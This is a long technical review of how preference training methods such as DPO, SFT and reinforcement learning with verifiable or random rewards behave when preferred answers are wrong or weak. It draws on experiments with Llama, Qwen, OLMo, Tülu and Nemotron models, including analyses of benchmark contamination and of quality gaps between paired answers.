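This happens because of how a model scores words. It has a vector for each word and a vector for the text so far, and a word's logit measures how well the two match. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" shifts the text's vector towards the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction can cancel much of what the two words share, including negation. The remainder may match an unrelated or opposite word better than it matches "No", and Razin and colleagues prove that the best-matching words gain most.

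For longer answers, they derived a similarity score from the model's internal representations of the two answers. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. The more similar the paired answers in a group were, the more the probability of the chosen answers fell, and in the least similar group it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the fall.

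In their largest experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers with refusals marked as better than compliant answers. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked between them. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals also dropped when they trained separately on the pairs in which neither answer was a refusal. If the model should refuse, both answers in those pairs are wrong. This result doesn't show what happens when the less wrong answer is preferred, though, because the reward model did not score the compliant answers by how close they came to refusing.

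If the chosen answer is false, a fall in its probability does no harm in itself. The effect depends on where that probability goes, which *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) observes is not constrained by the DPO loss. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) explains why displacement is a particular worry in mathematics, where only a few answers are correct. Probability lost by a correct chosen answer will probably go to a wrong one. By the same reasoning, probability lost by a wrong chosen answer has few correct answers to go to, unless the model already gives one of them a good share. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that a lower DPO loss need not mean better answers, because the model may have moved towards bad answers that the data do not cover.

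Displacement also tends to persist. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen answers that became less likely in the first pass through the data kept falling in each of the next three. A modified loss cut that to 4.21%. Some developers add an SFT term to the DPO loss to keep the chosen answer's probability from falling. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) credits such a term with largely suppressing the decline in its own runs, although it did not test training without the term. Such remedies also keep up the chosen answer's probability when that answer is wrong.

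### Sound labels, wrong order

DPO can also get an order backwards when the labels are as good as labels can be. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, construct a case with three answers: a best one worth 2, a middling one worth 1 and a bad one worth 0. The model begins by giving each a third of the probability. It has a single parameter, θ, and sets the three in these proportions:

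best : middling : bad = e^−θ : e^θ : 1

Raising θ makes the middling answer more likely and the best one less likely, and lowering θ does the reverse. Suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between the middling answer and the bad one, and that the labels follow the true values exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula prescribes. The middling answer then usually wins, and the model can fit those labels only by raising θ. At θ = 0.4 the probabilities are 0.21 for the best answer, 0.47 for the middling one and 0.32 for the bad one, and the average value has dropped from 1 to 0.90. If most comparisons had been between the best and middling answers, training would have lowered θ instead, and at θ = −0.4 the average value would be 1.16.

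More data would not help, because the example already assumes unlimited labels and perfect optimisation. The error arises because the model is too inflexible to represent the true values and the choice of which answers to compare is lopsided. A one-parameter model is an extreme simplification, but Gopalan and colleagues argue that real language models are in the same position, since they have far fewer parameters than there are possible answers. In preference data on hard questions, if the model rarely produces a correct answer, most comparisons will be between wrong ones, and the model may fit those at the correct answer's expense.

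Often, though, DPO doesn't change which of two answers the model gives the higher probability. Chen and colleagues used it to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's human preferences. In some training pairs, the starting model gave the rejected answer the higher probability. DPO had reversed the order in fewer than 10% of these pairs when the loss on held-out data was at its lowest.

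The weight helps to explain this. *FocalPO* (2025) describes it as emphasising pairs that the model struggles to rank, but the weight depends only on how far the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities has moved since training began, not on which answer is now more likely. Suppose the starting model's log-probability is 50 higher for the rejected answer than for the preferred one, which can easily happen with long answers. With β = 0.1, once training has closed 30 of that 50, the weight has already fallen to 0.05, though the rejected answer's log-probability is still 20 higher. Chen and colleagues prove that if the starting difference is c, the order flips only once the loss on that pair has fallen to −log σ(βc). The loss starts at 0.69 and must fall to 0.13 for c = 20, or to 0.007 for c = 50.

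Their experiments used one dataset, and comparing total log-probabilities penalises longer answers, which labellers often prefer. The algebra doesn't depend on either, and it also applies to reversed labels. When the starting model strongly favours the correct answer, a label that marks the wrong answer as preferred is just as unlikely to flip the order, although it still narrows the lead. The inertia that makes DPO slow to correct a model's mistakes therefore also makes it slow to adopt a labeller's mistakes.

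### Copying the answer or learning to score it

SFT on the chosen answers gives no such protection. Its loss, −log π(y⁺|x), does not include the rejected answer, so the model only learns to produce the chosen one. In the first three-answer example, one SFT step of size 1 on B's logits takes B's probability to 0.56 and A's to 0.15, whereas DPO leaves A at 0.19 when B reaches 0.56. With enough repetition, B goes to 1 and A to 0, however bad C was.

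SFT does better when the pairs are random samples from the model, because the correct answer appears in some of them and wins. Zhang and Ranganath show that SFT on the winners multiplies each answer's probability by its average chance of winning a comparison, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and the labeller makes no mistakes, their chances of winning are 0.9, 0.65 and 0.25, counting a tie between identical answers as half a win. The new probabilities are 0.36 for A, 0.39 for B and 0.25 for C. The model has improved, but its most common answer is still wrong, because B appeared in the pairs more often than A.

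A reward model trained on B over C learns to score B higher, not to copy it. Its score for A depends on what it has learned from this and other pairs. Reinforcement learning then has the language model write new answers and makes those that score well more likely. The pair is equally compatible with learning to reward accuracy and learning to reward something that A lacks, such as a confident tone. With β = 1 and scores of 1 for B and 0 for C, the exact solution from which DPO is derived gives A a final probability of 0.53 if the reward model has learned to reward accuracy and scores A at 2. The probability is 0.13 if it has learned to reward what A lacks and scores A at 0.

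A reversed label that ranks B above A has a more direct effect. The reward model learns the wrong ranking, and later optimisation acts on it wherever the same features appear, including in answers that no labeller has seen. The penalty for straying from the reference model limits this effect. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is meant to keep the language model among answers that the reward model scores accurately. It therefore offers less protection when the scores for those answers are also wrong.

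Wrong labels aren't always the main problem in training. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia-2.8B with reinforcement learning and got much smaller gains than the theory predicts. They then replaced the learned reward model with the judge that had set the labels. This removed all of the reward model's errors, but the results got worse. They attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of the optimisation.

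## Can a model become more accurate when the preferred answer is wrong?

A model can become more accurate after training on pairs in which every preferred answer is wrong. Two teams have reported this, one with gains of several points on small tests and the other with a gain of about one point. The models may not have learned from the labels, though, since some models have gained more than 20 points from random rewards in reinforcement learning.

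### Ranking answers that are all wrong

Yao and colleagues were interested in questions too hard for anyone to answer, and simulated them with questions whose answers they knew. They had Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each write ten answers to every question, then discarded the correct ones.

To check whether a labeller had ranked two wrong answers correctly, Yao and colleagues used the measures of wrongness already introduced for routes, puzzles and biographies, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A route scores 1 minus its excess length divided by the largest possible excess. If the best route has length 5 and the longest has length 15, a route of length 8 scores 0.7 and one of length 11 scores 0.4. For a fourth task, multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, they used scores from Vera, a model that estimates how plausible a statement is, so the "true" order on that task is itself a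 model judgement.

Yao and colleagues then tried several ways of labelling the pairs. Preferring the longer answer agreed with the measures slightly less than half the time. Preferring the answer that a model gave more often agreed about 57% of the time. The best method was to have GPT-4o grade each answer from 0 to 5 and prefer the higher grade. With this method, 70.9% of the labels were right when they kept only the tenth of pairs with the widest gaps between grades, and 64.1% were right when they kept the half with the widest gaps. The average over all the methods and labellers was 55.3%, not far above guessing.

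The experiment's conditions were also more favourable than those it imitates, because Yao and colleagues used the answer key to remove the correct answers. A developer without a key would have some correct answers among the wrong ones, and a labeller this unreliable would sometimes reject the correct ones.

### What the training changed

Yao and colleagues used DPO to train eight versions of Llama 3 8B, each on 4,000 wrong-over-wrong pairs. They used four sets of labels: GPT-4o's direct comparisons, its grades on the half of pairs with the widest gaps, its grades on the tenth with the widest gaps, and the measures of wrongness themselves. For each set, they trained one version on Llama's own answers and one on answers from all three models. They also trained two versions on right-over-wrong pairs, except for the biographies.

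| Task | Before training | Wrong over wrong, mean of eight versions | Wrong over wrong, best version | Right over wrong, Llama's answers | Right over wrong, all three models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle with three blanks | 55.5% | 58.7% | 62.7% | 80.5% | 78.7% |
| Biographies | 2.7% | 8.0% | 12.9% | – | – |
| Everyday situations | 66.9% | 68.3% | 69.8% | 69.2% | 71.1% |
| Shortest route | 14.2% | 22.5% | 30.3% | 15.3% | 26.8% |

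Wrong-over-wrong training raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 points over the four tasks and eight versions. The remaining wrong answers also became less wrong, by 0.074 on the scale from 0 to 1. On the three tasks other than the biographies, the better of the two right-over-wrong versions gained an average of 13.4 points, while the best wrong-over-wrong version gained 6.4.

Most of the advantage of right-over-wrong pairs comes from the puzzle. On shortest routes, wrong-over-wrong pairs did better. The best wrong-over-wrong version trained on Llama's own answers reached 29.2%, against 15.3% for right over wrong. Llama rarely found the shortest route, so it probably supplied few right answers to prefer, whereas any two wrong routes of different lengths can make a pair. Training on an equal mix of the two kinds of pairs, with labels from the measures of wrongness, gained about as much as the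 best right-over-wrong training.

The test sets were small, because Yao and colleagues kept only about a tenth of the questions for testing. That left about 62 questions for each of three tasks and 38 for the fourth. On the larger tests, 4.5 points is about three questions. The 16-point rise on shortest routes is about ten questions and less likely to be luck, although it is the best of eight results. All eight versions improved on the puzzle, the biographies and the routes. This is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be, because all the versions started from the same model and took the same tests.

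The gains also barely carried over to related tasks. Yao and colleagues took the versions trained on everyday situations and routes and tested them on two such tasks, completing a description of an event and finding the maximum flow through a network. Average accuracy on these tasks rose by 0.2 points.

### More accurate labels, no larger gain

More accurate labels did not produce larger gains, although they should have if the model had improved by learning from them which wrong answer was better. Labels taken from the measures of wrongness, which count as perfectly accurate here, raised the model's accuracy by 4.1 and 4.9 points. GPT-4o's widest-gap labels raised it by 6.0 and 7.0 points, although roughly three in ten of them were wrong. Across all the versions, Yao and colleagues found no significant link between the accuracy of the labels and the gain in correct answers. More accurate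 labels clearly went with larger gains only on the biographies.

The pairs with GPT-4o's widest gaps may be those whose answers really differ a lot, so that a model learns more from each correct label. That would fit the hypothesis that the quality gap within a pair matters more than the quality of either answer. Alternatively, the measures may be too crude. They may check only the final answer, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, while GPT-4o also read the reasoning. If so, some of its "wrong" labels went to the answer with the better reasoning.

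Yao and colleagues did not train a version on the same pairs with the preferred answer in each picked at random. That comparison would have shown how much of the gain depended on the labels.

### The same problems, four kinds of pair

An experiment by Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, comes closer to this control. They had Nemotron-4B, a small reasoning model, write several solutions to each of 3,500 mathematics problems. They then built four sets of pairs from these solutions, one for each combination of right and wrong answers, and used DPO to train Nemotron-8B, a larger model of the same family, on each set.

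| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | about 71.1% | about 56.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 73.0% | 57.26% |
| Right | Right | between 71.9% and 73.0% | 56.72% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 71.9% | 57.09% |
| Wrong | Right | between 71.9% and 73.0% | 56.63% |

The mathematics score is an average over seven test sets, from school arithmetic to competition problems. The science score covers two test sets, one of general exam questions and one of questions about theorems. Its starting value is the unweighted mean of the untrained model's scores on those two sets.

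The last row is surprising because every label in that set is reversed, yet the model became slightly better at mathematics and no worse at science. Lee and colleagues conclude that correctness contributes to what the model learns but isn't the dominant factor, and that much of the useful signal comes from the quality of the reasoning.

On science, the rejected answer seems to matter more than the preferred one. The two versions that rejected wrong answers scored 0.5 points higher on average than the two that rejected right ones, while preferring right answers instead of wrong ones made a difference of only 0.13 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid flawed reasoning carries over to new subjects better than learning to imitate correct solutions. They link this to other researchers' finding that DPO often works mainly by making the rejected answer less likely.

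### Are differences this small real?

Lee and colleagues report neither repeated training runs nor error bars, so the effect of chance has to be estimated from the tests. The model answered at a temperature of 0.7, so its answers vary between attempts. On four of the seven mathematics sets, it answered each question only once. One of these, Minerva-Math, has 272 problems, and the untrained model gets 52.9% of them right. The standard error of such a score, √(p(1 − p)/n), is at most 3 points, which would move the seven-set average by 0.4 points. The same calculation across all seven sets gives a standard error of up to about one point for the difference between two versions. Random variation in the answers could therefore explain the whole range from 71.9% to 73.0%, even without any variation between training runs.

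All four versions beat the untrained model in mathematics. But each comparison uses the same measurement of that model, and if that measurement was low by chance, all four would seem to have improved. Lee and colleagues also kept the best-performing checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each training run. If they chose it using these same tests, the choice would have raised only the trained versions' scores.

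The best kind of pair raised accuracy by 1.9 points and the worst by 0.8, which is less than half as much. The differences look small because the training had a small effect, so even if the numbers are exact, they don't show that correctness matters little. Nemotron-8B already solved 91% of the MATH-500 problems before training and had little room to improve. Llama 3 8B had much more room on the three-blank puzzle, where right-over-wrong pairs raised its accuracy by 23 to 25 points and wrong-over-wrong pairs by 7 at most.

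Yao and colleagues tried to prefer the less wrong of two answers, but Lee and colleagues describe no rule for ordering two answers that were both wrong. If the order was arbitrary, training towards better reasoning on some pairs would roughly cancel training towards worse reasoning on others, and the 0.8-point gain in the wrong-over-wrong row would need some other cause.

### Better steps in a wrong answer

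Preferring a wrong answer that uses a sound method can make a model use that method more often, as in the 17 × 24 example. Small improvements in each step compound over a long solution. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 93%, it solves 48%. A wrong-over-wrong pair could produce this improvement if the preferred answer has fewer faulty steps than the rejected one.

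By this account, wrong preferred answers should help most when an answer has many parts. This roughly matches Yao and colleagues' results, where average gains were 8.3 points on shortest routes and 5.3 on biographies, but 1.4 on multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The researchers explain the gap differently, noting that routes and biographies are open-ended, while a multiple-choice question leaves the model few options to move between.

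Lee and colleagues tried to find out which features of the reasoning matter. For this they used a new set of 16,500 pairs, with solutions by s1-32B, a fairly strong reasoning model, preferred to solutions by the much smaller s1-3B. A third model, GPT-OSS-120b, graded every solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

- factuality, meaning that the solution uses the values and conditions given in the problem;
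- strategy coherence, meaning that the overall plan suits the problem;
- step coherence, meaning that each step follows from the one before;
- computational precision, meaning that the calculations are right;
- signal-to-noise, meaning that the solution contains little padding or repetition.

For each quality, Nemotron-8B was trained on the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 pairs whose two solutions differed most in that quality. With only 1,000 pairs, accuracy rose by up to 2 points on the easier mathematics sets, 2.3 on the harder ones and 0.8 on science. With 5,000 pairs, accuracy on the harder mathematics sets came within 0.65 points of the roughly 60% achieved with the full set. Choosing pairs by step coherence gave the most consistent results.

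This is weaker support for the role of reasoning than it looks. The five qualities overlap heavily. Of the top 1,000 pairs chosen for step coherence, 87.1% were also chosen for strategy coherence. Lee and colleagues report no training on 1,000 random pairs, so perhaps any 1,000 would have done nearly as well. Correctness also varies along with the reasoning, since s1-32B solves 92.6% of MATH-500 and s1-3B only 61.0%. In many of the pairs with the widest gap in step coherence, the preferred answer is therefore probably right and the rejected one wrong. A cleaner test would use pairs of wrong answers and vary only the quality of their steps.

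### Gains from random rewards

The gains may also arise because training draws out an ability the model already had. A model may be able to solve a problem but lay out its answer badly, stop too early or use a poor method. Almost any training on mathematics might correct these faults, whether or not the preferred answers are correct.

Researchers have studied this most thoroughly in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. There are no preference pairs here. The model writes a group of answers to a problem, and a program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then gives answer i the weight

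Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where rᵢ is its reward. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and answers with negative weights less likely.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the program's verdicts with random ones, so right and wrong answers had the same chance of a positive weight. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 with true rewards. An early version of the paper reported a gain of 24.6 points for a model rewarded for matching an incorrect answer, as quoted by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who question the baselines used in several such papers.

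Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo2 (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI) instead improved little or got worse. Even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems. This matters beyond this experiment because 44 of the 46 training studies in their review used a Qwen model.

### Did the model remember the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen had seen the test questions before. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3.8%. Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. On LiveMathBench problems from 2025, which were released after the model, Qwen reproduced none and answered 2% correctly.

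Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, with five or ten operations each, and trained Qwen on them. True rewards steadily improved its results. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most slight gains, which faded on the ten-operation problems. When they inverted the rewards, so that better answers received lower rewards, performance quickly collapsed.

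They also found that the starting score understated the model's ability. Qwen's base model had never learned the chat format that researchers usually use for the questions, and it did much better without it. Wu and colleagues attribute much of the apparent gain to the model getting used to the format. Chandak and colleagues similarly argue that training should at least beat what the model could do beforehand with a few worked examples in its prompt.

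Memory explains how the model had the answers, but not how random rewards could make it give them more often. *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. Typically the new probability must stay between 0.8 and 1.2 times the old one. According to Wu and colleagues' analysis, when rewards are random, a token whose probability has moved outside this range is, on average, pushed back towards it. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the range is 0.4 to 0.6, so corrections can go in either direction. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so corrections can only go upwards. Clipping therefore strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. In Qwen's case, that could be recalling a memorised solution or, as Shao and colleagues believe, reasoning in the style of computer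 code.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to teach the model anything useful, although it does make the model's output less varied. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from the makers of Qwen. Their own explanation is that random rewards do less harm to accurate models because they reward fewer wrong answers. When a model gets eight of ten answers right, a coin toss rewards one wrong answer on average, compared with four when the model gets only two right. However, they ran most of their tests on MATH-500, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues consider compromised for Qwen. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and colleagues, who saw no consistent improvement from random rewards and sometimes a decline.

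### A model that is ready to improve

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations on copies of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its original training. It used newly generated arithmetic word problems, so the model can't have remembered the answers.

The earliest copies of the model learned almost nothing from either kind of reward. A copy saved at the end of the first training phase, which used mostly web text, started at 2.5% and gained 79.5 points from true rewards but only 4.3 from random ones. The developers then trained the model on a smaller, carefully selected set of texts. A copy saved soon after this change started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards.

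The eight runs behind that average varied widely, and the four that ended between 59.0% and 77.5% account for most of the gain. Across twelve copies from this second phase, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10 points on average. A developer could identify the successful runs only by checking their answers, which means using the information that the random rewards left out.

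Mao and colleagues also tested whether accurate models gain more simply because they have fewer wrong answers to reward. They trained the copies from just before and just after the change on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later copy gained 4.5 points and the earlier copy 0.6 when the earlier copy had written the answers, and the gains were 13.7 and 2.9 when the later copy had written them. Both copies were rewarded for the same wrong answers, so the number of wrong answers can't explain the difference.

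In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on the last line. In the best of 32 runs, a copy of the model improved from 20.5% to 68.5% accuracy, although its training included no real problems. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The copies that improved can't have learned new mathematics from this training, so they must have become better at using what the model already knew. Mao and colleagues concede that the change may be as superficial as producing answers more reliably.

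These results make it hard to attribute the whole effect to memorized test questions, but memorization may still explain most of Qwen's gain on MATH-500. Different explanations could be right for different models.

### What this means for preference pairs

Clipping can't explain the gains from wrong preferred answers, because DPO doesn't use it. Training could still be drawing out existing ability. Mao and colleagues saw a similar progression across OLMo's checkpoints when they used supervised fine-tuning with the numbers masked, so the effect probably doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

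This explanation fits Lee and colleagues' results better than Yao and colleagues'. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, all four kinds of pair produced similar gains, including the kind with every label reversed. If those gains are real, most of them can't come from the order of the answers. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3 8B roughly doubled its accuracy on shortest routes in the two best versions, whereas Llama models have usually gained little from random rewards. Some of that improvement probably came from learning to prefer shorter routes, but only training on the same pairs in random or reversed order could confirm it.

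The reversed pairs did no harm, whereas inverted rewards ruined Qwen's arithmetic. Lee and colleagues trained with a very low learning rate, which limits the damage that bad labels can do. The two methods also differ in which wrong answers they favour. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers, and an inverted reward favours every new kind of wrong answer the model produces. A fixed set of reversed pairs directly favours only the wrong answers it contains, many of which may consist largely of correct steps.

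## Can a preferred answer worse than the model's own still improve it?

A model can improve by learning to prefer answers that are worse than its own. In the clearest case, one model's average score rose by 2.1 points although the preferred answers came from a model that scored 11.4 points lower. A larger gain, of about six points, came from preferred answers roughly as good as the model's own. Two other teams, who started from the same model, found that better preferred answers help much more, at least in chat.

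### Learning from the difference

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) removed from the UltraFeedback dataset every answer by a model that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, in Chatbot Arena's human votes. SFT on the remaining preferred answers lowered Llama-3.2-3B's average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0. DPO on the same answers, each paired with a worse one, raised it from 57.8 to 59.0. The larger Llama-3.1-8B, which averaged 63.9 before either method, averaged 56.1 after SFT and 64.5 after DPO.

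Their explanation is that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if neither is worth imitating. To state this precisely, let μ(x, y) be the quality of answer y to prompt x, by whatever measure the developer cares about. According to the delta learning hypothesis, there are natural preference pairs with μ(x, y⁺) > μ(x, y⁻) that meet two conditions:

- **Low absolute quality:** the preferred answer is no better than what the model can already do, so SFT on it harms the model or at best doesn't help.
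- **Extrapolated gain:** preference training on the pair takes the model beyond the quality of the preferred answer.

A model that starts out better than the preferred answer meets the second condition before training begins. Geng and colleagues tested the more interesting claim, that training on such an answer also improves the model over its own starting point. The hypothesis is only that some pairs with a quality gap produce this improvement, and some of the pairs they tested did not.

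### Three headings over two

Geng and colleagues first measured an answer's quality by its number of bold headings, which are easy to count. When asked to include bold sections, Llama-3.2-3B wrote 5.9 headings on average. They then trained the model in several ways.

| Training | Headings in preferred answer | Headings in rejected answer | Headings written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
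| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three headings lowered the number of headings in the model's answers towards three. DPO that preferred answers with three headings to answers with two raised the number to 81.1, by which point nearly every word had become a heading. Preferring the answers with two headings instead cut the number to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing. The increase therefore came from which answer was preferred, not from DPO itself.

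The pair trains the model to write more headings but doesn't limit how many. Strengthening the model's general tendency to write headings keeps lowering the DPO loss long after the model has passed three headings, so a developer who wanted seven or eight would have got 81.

Overshooting is harmless if the two answers differ only in accuracy, because an answer can't be too accurate. But more accurate answers are often also longer or more cautious, and a model can overdo both. SFT can overshoot too, since training on answers with nine headings led the model to write 24.6 headings.

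In a second controlled test, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 prompts to prefer its own answers to those of Llama-3.2-3B, so no preferred answer could be better than what the model already wrote. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7 and training on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. These changes are in the directions the hypothesis predicts, but differences of about a point or less are much weaker evidence than the paper's headings imply.

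### Small models as teachers

The large test used Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers had collected strong models' answers to about 271,000 prompts and used GPT-4o to score the answers, at a cost of roughly $10,000. They then used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had only been through supervised fine-tuning.

Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model but replaced the answers. One small model wrote all the preferred answers, and the next smaller model in the same family wrote all the rejected ones. The labels depended only on model size, so nobody compared the answers.

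| Preference data | Average score of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Tülu's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original data, labelled by GPT-4o | – | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap datasets performed as well as the original. Data from the same Qwen models also raised the average score of another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0. The preference data made by its developers raised it to 54.8.

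The result of 63.4 is striking for its low cost, but it isn't a clean test of learning from worse answers, because Qwen 2.5 3B had a slightly higher average than Tülu and beat it on seven of the eleven benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen scored 63.1 and Tülu scored 31.2. Tülu gained an average of 8.1 points on the seven benchmarks where Qwen was stronger, but only 2.6 on the four where Qwen was weaker. Much of the improvement could therefore be ordinary learning from a better model.

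The pairs from Qwen 2.5 1.5B are a fairer test. This model was no better than Tülu on any benchmark except MATH, yet Tülu still improved. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen scored 66.2 and Tülu rose from 76.0 to 79.8. MATH accounts for nearly two fifths of the total gain, and the average gain on the other ten benchmarks was about 1.4 points. So worse answers did help, but by less than the headline result suggests.

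### Labels that follow model size

A smaller model sometimes writes the better answer, so always marking the larger model's answer as preferred must reverse some pairs. Geng and colleagues checked how many by having GPT-4o relabel the pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based labels on 80.5% of the pairs. If it were always right, the other 19.5% would be reversed.

Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the size rule. Either the reversed labels did little damage, or GPT-4o made enough mistakes to cancel the benefit of correcting them. Most of the difference came from AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that uses a language model as judge and corrects for length. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer, which the correction penalises.

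Model size is also a poor guide to some qualities. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to trick into unsafe answers than the 1.5B model, with an average resistance score of 57.6 against 71.1. After training on pairs in which the 3B model's answer was preferred, Tülu's resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suspect that these pairs trained Tülu to be less resistant. The prompts may be partly responsible, because training on the original data also lowered resistance, to 79.1.

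### How wide the gap has to be

To study how the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers affects training, Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets, one for every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. Tülu's performance after training rose with the average score gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The original Tülu data followed the same trend, which helps to explain why pairs with preferred answers from Qwen 2.5 3B could match it. GPT-4o gave those preferred answers an average of 3.98, compared with 4.44 for the ones in the original data, but both datasets had gaps above 0.55.

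The pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B models improved Tülu less than the gap between their answers would predict. Geng and colleagues think the preferred answers were too far below Tülu's own level. With SFT, better answers gave better results across the whole range. SFT helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than Tülu, and even SFT on the 72B model's answers gained less than DPO with preferred answers from the 3B model.

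Training on two datasets made Tülu worse than before. Both paired a preferred answer from the 72B model with a rejected answer from the 32B or 14B model, so both answers were usually much better than Tülu's own. The probability of both fell during training, and Geng and colleagues suggest that DPO was suppressing good behaviour along with the rejected answers. Because the preferred answers were only slightly better than the rejected ones, the pairs provided little benefit to offset this. A developer who pays for excellent answers on both sides of a pair may therefore do worse than one who uses two small models.

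### Why two weak teachers can be enough

Geng and colleagues proved a version of the effect for logistic regression, a model simple enough to analyse fully. Each question is a list of d random numbers, and the answer is yes if their sum, weighted by the correct weights θ*, is positive and no otherwise. A model is any other set of weights, and its quality, α, is the cosine of the angle between those weights and θ*. Its accuracy is 1 − arccos(α)/π, so a model with α = 1 is always right and one with α = 0 does no better than guessing.

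Two teacher models answer each question. Training pushes a student model towards one teacher's answer and away from the other's, whether or not the preferred answer is correct. When the teachers agree, the two pushes cancel. Over many questions, the student's weights move in the direction θ_c − θ_r, where θ_c and θ_r are the preferred and rejected teachers' weights, each scaled to length 1.

Part of this movement is towards the correct weights. Its size is α_c − α_r, which is positive whenever the preferred teacher is the better one, even if both are poor. The rest comes from the teachers' errors. Let e be the part of a model's scaled weights that doesn't point along the correct ones, with e₀ for the student, e_c for the preferred teacher and e_r for the rejected one. Training improves the student, at least at first, if

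κ = (α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀E > 0, where E = e₀ · (e_c − e_r)

Here α₀ is the student's quality. E is positive if the student's errors resemble the preferred teacher's more than the rejected teacher's.

If α_c = 0.3, α_r = 0.1 and α₀ = 0.6, the teachers are right on 59.7% and 53.2% of questions, and the student is already right on 70.5%. The useful term is (0.3 − 0.1)(1 − 0.6²) = 0.128. The teachers' errors outweigh it if 0.6E > 0.128, so if E is above about 0.21.

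Whether that happens depends on which teacher's errors the student shares. If the preferred teacher's errors point exactly the same way as the student's, while the rejected teacher's are unrelated, E is 0.76, κ is −0.33, and training makes the student worse. If the teachers' accuracies stay the same but the student instead shares its errors with the rejected teacher, E is −0.80 and κ rises to 0.61, because training pushes the student away from its own errors.

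A better student has less to gain from the same teachers. At α₀ = 0.9, the useful term is only 0.038, so a small overlap in errors is enough to cancel it.

### Right more often, on average

The theorem requires the preferred teacher to be right more often than the rejected one overall, but not on every question. If the errors of the two teachers in the example are unrelated, the teachers disagree on 49% of questions, and the preferred one is wrong in 43% of those disagreements. Nearly half of the labels the student learns from are therefore reversed, yet it still improves if E is small. But if the developer has misjudged which teacher is better, the useful term becomes −0.128, and only a favourable pattern of errors can prevent harm.

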